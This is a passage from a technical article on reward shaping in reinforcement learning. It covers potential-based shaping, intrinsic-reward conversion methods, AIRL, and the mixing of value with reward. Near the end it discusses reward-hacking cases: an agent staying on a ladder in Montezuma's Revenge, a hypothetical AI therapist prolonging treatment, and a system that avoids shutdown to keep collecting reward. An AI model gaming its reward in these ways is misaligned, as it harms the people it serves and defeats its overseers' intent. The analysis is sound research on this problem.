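The proof is the same, because the potential the agent gains on entering a state is still the potential it loses on leaving. A program that updates the discriminator only between episodes meets this requirement automatically. If it updates the discriminator mid-episode, it has to store the old score for one more step. Suppose the agent enters a state with a score of 0.5, and an update then raises the score to 0.8. If the program uses the new score when the agent leaves, the gain and loss differ by 0.3 and no longer cancel. The agent can influence which states this happens in, so the theorem no longer applies.

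Even in a correct program, updating Φ can leave an agent with outdated value estimates. The agent's estimate for each action was lower than the action's value under the original reward by the old Φ, and it should now be lower by the new Φ. Until the estimates adjust, they may rank actions wrongly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys rewards that change during training and finds little theory on how they interact with neural networks, stored experience or value estimates computed from other estimates. Most algorithms that would use a retrained discriminator have at least one of these features.

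### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged once learning is complete, but an agent with finite training may never find one. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates of its future returns. Learning is much faster when those estimates are good and slower when they are bad.

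A potential also can't correct a wrong task reward. If the task reward wrongly rewards holding a book against the shelf with the gripper, the best policy with shaping is still to hold it there. Adding a second classifier that detects this would not help if its score were used as a potential, because its total effect would cancel like that of any other potential. The designer has to change the task reward itself, for example by multiplying the two classifiers' scores.

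If the score is the only reward, the potential form gives every policy the same return, −Φ(s₀), so there is nothing to learn. Imitation and skill discovery usually have no task reward, so the potential form can't make their discriminators safe. Bahrpeyma accordingly separates rewards that supplement a task reward from learned rewards that replace it. Whether a replacement preserves the best policy is undefined unless the designer has explicitly tied it to the original task.

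The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping useless in some language-model training. In group-relative training without discounting, a potential adds the same −Φ(s₀) to the reward of every response to a prompt, which has no effect. Potentials help only algorithms that use rewards within an episode, such as those that estimate a value for each state.

### Converting an arbitrary reward

Many useful intrinsic rewards are not differences of potentials. An exploration bonus, for instance, depends on everything the agent has visited. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to convert such rewards, called PBIM (potential-based intrinsic motivation). The agent receives the intrinsic reward as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts all of it. To make up for discounting, the program divides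 each earlier reward by γ once for every step that has passed since.

Suppose the robot receives a score of 0.8 at each of two steps and the episode ends on the third. The last reward is then −(0.8/0.99² + 0.8/0.99) = −1.624. Discounted to the start of the episode, the three rewards are 0.8, 0.792 and −1.592, which add up to zero.

The proof requires that an intrinsic reward not depend on actions the agent takes later. A discriminator that scores each state when the agent reaches it meets this condition, as do most exploration bonuses. Empowerment, which measures how much an agent's future actions can influence its surroundings, does not meet it.

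The correction is deliberately late because the agent takes a long time to learn that it cancels the intrinsic reward, and until then the reward guides exploration. But a large penalty at the end of every episode can also teach the agent to avoid the states where episodes end, including the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a normalised version that subtracts the running average of the intrinsic reward, so that the final correction averages zero.

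The group's longer paper generalises the method to generalised reward matching (GRM), in which the program may take back each reward at any later time. In the version they tested, this happens after D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 0 the agent gets no intrinsic reward, and with a very large D the method is PBIM. With D = 1, a robot waiting outside the door receives 0.8 − 0.8/0.99 = −0.008 per step, almost the same as with the score as a potential. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the best policies can be written in GRM form.

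### Results in small environments

Both papers test the methods in DoorKey, an 8 × 8 grid in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The task reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The intrinsic reward for visiting a position is α/n, where n is the number of visits to that position in the current episode and α sets the size of the reward.

For an agent about to reach the goal, Forbes and colleagues derive a condition for when waiting pays. For a wait of one step on a square that the agent has already visited n times, it is

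1 − γ < α/(n + 1)

The left side is the cost of delay and the right side the bonus for another visit. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the bonus is at most 0.0025 and the delay costs 0.01, so waiting in place never pays. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, it pays up to three times on each square. These are the results for the second setting, where a failed episode lasts up to 640 steps:

| Added reward | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
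|---|---|---|
| None | never | 634.8 |
| Unmodified bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | never | 634.7 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 10, not normalised | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 1, not normalised | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

The agent needed the bonus to learn the task, but the unmodified bonus also taught it to take longer than necessary. Taking the bonus back after a short delay gave both fast learning and short episodes. PBIM without normalisation preserves the best policies, as the other versions do, but the agent never learned the task with it, so that guarantee didn't help in choosing among them. The reported spread is across 16 parallel copies of the environment, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

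In the milder setting, the benefit was small. Normalised PBIM ended with 36.4 steps per episode, compared with 37.3 for the unmodified bonus and 35.9 for no bonus. It converged after 1.67 million steps, compared with 1.46 million for the unmodified bonus and 2.95 million for no bonus.

A second test used a grid where the shortest path runs along a cliff. The intrinsic reward was the novelty bonus from random network distillation (RND), weighted heavily enough to distract the agent. In the original paper, agents trained with RND or unnormalised PBIM never reached the goal, while agents trained with normalised PBIM did as well as those with no bonus. In the longer paper, the agent with no bonus found the best path after about 500 episodes, while the agent with RND needed about 4,000 to reach a similar reward. These results support the claim that the conversion limits the damage from an unhelpful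 bonus.

The researchers also lengthened the cliff to 50 squares, expecting the intrinsic reward to become necessary. But with 10,000 episodes of training, the agent without any bonus was still among the best, and the others took at most one more step on average. The conversion takes almost no compute, but these experiments left open whether it would work in an environment that an agent can't solve without a bonus.

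### Adjusting the weight instead

Another approach keeps the intrinsic reward as it is and changes its weight during training. In EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation; Chen and colleagues, 2022), the agent maximises the sum of the task and intrinsic rewards, under the constraint that its task return is no lower than it could achieve by pursuing the task reward alone. If the agent violates this constraint, the algorithm gives the task reward more weight.

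In the door example, the robot that waits forever has a task return of 0 instead of 10. The weight of the task reward therefore rises until it exceeds eight times the weight of the score, and driving through becomes the best policy. The designer doesn't have to know this factor beforehand. In practice, however, the program has to estimate what the agent could achieve without the bonus, and there is no way to know this for a task the agent has never solved. Forbes and colleagues object that EIPO doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same, and that it needs extra networks, settings and optimisation steps.

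Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), a method published the same year, reduces the weight to zero before training ends. From then on only the task reward counts, so the best policies are those of the original task. By then, the agent must have learned enough to do the task without the bonus.

### A test in Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to get through long sequences of obstacles before it earns any points, and agents without an exploration bonus rarely earn any. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their earlier methods with plain RND on this game, and none of them did better.

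PBIM never earned any points. Its final correction divides all the intrinsic reward by γ once per step, so the correction grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If the robot outside the door waits for 99 steps, the correction on step 100 is −136. On step 1,000 it is about −1.8 million. This is mathematically right, because discounting shrinks the −1.8 million back to −80, but a neural network can hardly learn from a reward of that size. The result comes from only one run of each version of PBIM, but further runs would probably fail too, because the failure follows so directly from the size of the correction.

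GRM did best with a delay of one step but was still significantly worse than RND. PIES did well at first, but its scores fell rapidly as the weight of the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and they never recovered. PIES preserves the best policies by removing the bonus, so it is a poor fit for a game in which the agent still needs it.

The new method, ADOPS, changes the intrinsic reward only where that reward would reverse how an action compares with the current policy. Two networks separately estimate the future task reward and the future intrinsic reward. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy, ADOPS lowers the intrinsic reward just enough to keep the action worse overall. If an action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the intrinsic reward where necessary to keep the action at least as good overall.

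For the robot outside the door, driving through is worth 10 and waiting one step is worth 9.9. ADOPS with perfect estimates would cut the score of 0.8 to just under 0.1. The robot would still get some reward for being near the door, but always slightly less than it loses by waiting. Potentials can't do this, because they make the total intrinsic return the same for all actions.

In 20 runs per version, every version of the method scored higher than RND on average. The best one, which phases the corrections in gradually because the estimates are poor at the start, beat RND with a p-value of 0.038. This is modest evidence from a single game, and the comparison didn't include EIPO. The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy when a small change would clearly improve it, but the method works in environments without episodes and for intrinsic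 rewards that depend on later actions.

### Learning the reward and the shaping term apart

So far the designer has known which part of the reward specifies the task. An imitation discriminator has to infer the task from behaviour, and its reward can contain shaping that the designer didn't add. Suppose an expert at a fork always goes left because the left path to the goal is shorter. A discriminator that compares states and actions learns to reward turning left. This works while the left path is open, but the reward still favours turning left if the path is blocked.

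Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) tries to separate the two parts. Its discriminator has the form

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where s′ is the next state and π(a|s) is the policy's known probability for the action. The network g should learn the task reward and the network h a potential. This applies Finn and colleagues' idea of supplying the policy's density to single steps instead of whole trajectories.

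An ideal discriminator has odds equal to the expert's probability divided by the policy's, so f equals the logarithm of the expert's probability for the action. The theory assumes that this logarithm is the action's advantage, meaning its value minus the value of the state. If the true reward r depends only on the state and actions have certain outcomes, the advantage is

r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the value of a state for the expert. This has the same form as f, so g = r and h = V is a solution.

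It is the only solution, up to a constant, if the states are sufficiently linked. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

r(s) − g(s) + h(s) − V(s) = γ[h(s′) − V(s′)]

The left side doesn't depend on s′, so h − V must be the same for all states that the agent can reach in one step from s. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. If chains of these links connect all the states, h − V is a constant c, and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c. The discriminator has then recovered the task reward except for a constant added at each step, which can still favour long or short episodes.

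The separation fails if any of these conditions fails. If the agent alternates between two groups of states, no state leads directly to both groups, so g can be wrong by a different constant in each. If the true reward depends on the action, for example because movements use energy, g can't represent it. If outcomes are random, the value of the state that happened to follow differs from the average that the expert considered. An expert's habits also look like preferences, as in Finn and colleagues' method. AIRL is therefore most useful for tasks where actions have predictable results and success depends on the state alone, such as putting a book on a shelf.

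### Rewards that mix means with ends

Marklund and colleagues examine what happens if a reward mixes in the value of a state and nothing separates the two. They call a state that is good in itself a terminal goal and one that is good because of where it leads an instrumental goal. A reward r̂ conflates the two to a degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

Here r is the true reward, and V\* is the value of a state under the best policy. At β = 0 the reward is correct, and at β = 1 it consists only of value.

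The example has three states. The common state gives a true reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1 and the terminal goal gives a large reward M. In the first two states, the agent can stay or try to move to the next state. Moving out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, moving on from the instrumental goal always succeeds, and the terminal goal always leads back to the common state. Policies are compared by average reward per step, without discounting.

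With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, so it earns (20 − 1)/17 = 1.12 per step. The instrumental goal is worth 16.8 more than the common state, and the terminal goal is worth 18.9 more. The two values are close because the terminal goal is only one step away from the instrumental goal.

With β = 0.15, the instrumental goal's reward becomes 0.85 × (−1) + 0.15 × 16.8 = 1.66, and the terminal goal's becomes 19.8. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 1.66 per step, while one that keeps moving earns (1.66 + 19.8)/17 = 1.26. Staying is now best under the mixed reward, but its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

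| Policy | True reward per step | Mixed reward per step, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 1.12 | 1.26 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1.66 |

In this setting, the best policy changes once β exceeds about 0.13. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a β of 0.003 is enough to change it. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, the agent gets the worst possible average reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

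They explain this with the kind of geometry that Karwowski and colleagues applied to Goodhart's law. Because the agent can't visit the terminal goal often, the set of achievable visiting frequencies is a thin triangle. The true reward and the mixed one point in almost the same direction, but the triangle is so thin that the small difference changes which corner is best.

The example works only if the states with high reward are hard to revisit and the agent can stay in states with high value but poor reward. The door meets both conditions, since going through it ends the episode and the robot can wait outside indefinitely. A classifier trained on eventual success estimates value, so adding its score directly to the task reward conflates value with reward. Adding the change in value instead does no harm in the three-state example, because V\*(next state) − V\*(state) is zero for an agent that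 stays and sums to zero over every round trip. The average rewards therefore remain −1 and 1.12.

### Where the mixture comes from

A designer who knows that a score measures value can avoid this mistake. It is harder to avoid when the reward is learned from human choices, because people choose with the future in mind. Suppose someone compares two moves from the same state, one to state x and the other to state y. If they take into account what follows each move, they prefer x to the extent that V\*(x) exceeds V\*(y). The usual method of learning from preferences assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards r(x) and r(y). With unlimited data, it therefore learns a reward equal to V\* plus a constant, provided the comparisons link all the states.

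AIRL needs this same linking condition, but the result here is the opposite. AIRL has a separate term h that can absorb the value, while the preference method has no such term and puts the value into the learned reward. In the three-state example, the learned reward is 16.8 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and averages 2.1 for moving on. When people compare longer stretches of behaviour, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, which can be just as harmful.

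Something like this happened in experiments by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This fits the theory well, because climbing is valuable only for what it leads to, and the agent can stay on the ladder but can't complete the level twice. But this is only one case, and nobody varied the degree of conflation to test whether it caused the behavior.

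Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. During treatment, patients try to resist a compulsion for a minute at first and then for longer. If the learned reward function rewards each short success, the therapist could earn more by repeating the first exercise than by curing the patient, because a cure ends all further reward. In another scenario, people want an AI system to shut down, and the learned reward function rewards steps towards shutdown. The system could then earn more by staying on and repeating those steps.

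The paper cautions that its theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, and that rewards learned in practice are unlikely to be exact mixtures of r and V\*. Whether slight conflation matters in a real task depends on whether there is a state where the agent earns more reward by waiting than by moving on. If the agent can reach the terminal goal often, as with ε = 1, a β of 0.15 does no damage, because moving on earns far more than staying.

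Using the advantage as the reward would avoid the problem in principle, since the best action then earns zero and every other action earns less. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this preserves the best policies. But when their learned reward only approximated the advantage, agents that maximised it did poorly in a set of episodic tasks. When every good action earns almost zero, a small positive error anywhere the agent can linger is enough to make waiting worthwhile again.
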